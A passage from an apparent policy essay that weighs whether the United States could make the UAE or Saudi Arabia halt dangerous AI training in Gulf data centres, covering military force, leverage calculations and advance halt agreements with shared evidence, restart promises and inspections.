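The threat could also work without any attack, by reducing what the host expects to gain. In the third scenario, the host would prefer compliance to open refusal if it thought Washington had more than a 52 percent chance of destroying the work before the host benefited from it. That threshold would be lower if the host also counted the loss of its chips and buildings.

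Force works only if Washington can find the dangerous work in time and if destroying it removes the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies similar assumptions behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries in a halt agreement should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks it. Both assumptions are doubtful here. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that it is harder to see what a rival's project is doing than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. If someone has already copied the model elsewhere, destroying the data centre leaves the copy intact. Washington would then need the host's police and records even more, just after attacking the host.

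An attack could also kill American engineers, and it would give every other country that hosts American chips a reason to reconsider hosting them. Iran would benefit from any break between the United States and the UAE. The UAE plans to protect its data centres from Iran with measures that include electronic jamming, and some of these measures would also hinder the United States.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of deterrence by sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, AI Frontiers' reply to such critics, points out that the race for superintelligence would create dangerous tensions with or without a deterrence scheme. That is a fair reason to expect American leaders to consider force, but it doesn't show that force would succeed, and a government that could get a halt by consent would be foolish to try force first.

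### The ruler who would accept any sanction

Defenders of the opposite view can argue from the formula that leverage can never exceed L, because the difference between p and c cannot exceed 1. If American support is worth 100 to a ruler and he expects a net gain of 150 from AI supremacy, he should defy the order even if punishment is certain.

The arithmetic is correct, but few rulers would be in that position. Suppose supremacy is worth 1,000, ten times as much as everything the United States provides. If the training run has a one in ten chance of producing it, and the host has a one in five chance of ending up in control of the result, the expected gain is only 20, which is less than the baseline leverage of 40.

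The chance of control is low because an American company would own the leading model in the Gulf and employ the people who understand it. The UAE could seize the chips and perhaps the weights, but it would not get OpenAI's researchers, and its American rivals would keep improving their own models. But if AI systems learn to do most of the research, a stolen copy might be enough without them. And if G42 or Humain trained its own frontier model, the chance of control might be four in five, the expected gain would be 80, and baseline leverage would no longer be enough.

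The ruler would also have to survive until the AI system was finished. A system powerful enough to give him supremacy would frighten the United States, China and Iran, and he would face all three without American missile warnings. Most rulers would judge the risk too great. A ruler convinced that the system was weeks away and that he would control it might accept the risk, and no US threat would reliably stop him.

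### What the governments could agree beforehand

Delaney notes that an AI project has no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous enough to justify intervention. Unless Washington and the host government agree on one beforehand, they would have to argue about it during the crisis. An advance agreement could specify which kinds of training or behaviour allow a halt order, who may issue it, which official must respond, and how soon. They could also practise by pausing a cluster for an hour.

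Sharing evidence would do the most to reduce suspicion. Washington will not want to reveal intelligence sources or circulate instructions for misusing a model, but it could show the material to a few Emirati and Saudi experts cleared in advance, or let a third country assess the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. A similar British finding about a model in Abu Dhabi would be more believable than an American one, because Britain has less to gain from moving the work to the United States. A week would be too slow for some crises, so the evaluators would need access to the most powerful models before a crisis began.

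The agreement could promise equal treatment by tying halts to the kind of work rather than the country, so comparable American sites would have to stop at the same time. This would be the hardest promise for Washington to make. American developers would lobby against it, Congress might object, and a later president could ignore it. A weaker version would let Washington halt a Gulf site alone if it showed the host country evidence of a danger specific to that site.

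A promised restart would limit what the host gives up. The halt could expire after, say, 30 days unless Washington produced new evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access to AI models for countries that don't produce their own, and a halt agreement could include one. Promises about the distant future are the least believable, so some of the reward should arrive during the halt. Washington could meanwhile keep delivering chips, pay rent for the idle machines from an account funded beforehand, or lend the host computing time in America for safe work.

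Inspectors would need access before a crisis to learn what normal work looks like. They would need records of large training runs and the right to visit any site in the country, including those without American partners. The "digital embassies" that CSIS describes could complicate inspections, because they would let foreign governments keep data in Gulf data centres under their own laws. Unless the agreement covered them, a third country's digital embassy could be off limits to both Washington and the host.

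These measures reinforce each other. In the second scenario, suppose shared evidence raises the ruler's estimate of the probability of danger to 50 percent, a promised restart cuts V from 60 to 50, and the agreement as a whole lowers c to 0.1. The net gain from continuing falls from 40 to 10, and leverage rises from 40 to 50. The chance of detection needed to make honesty a better choice than hiding half the work then falls from 50 percent to 10 percent.

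Washington could propose this to the UAE when G42's licence exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027, and to Saudi Arabia when Humain next applies for a licence. Both governments would probably ask for more in return if they thought a crisis was close.
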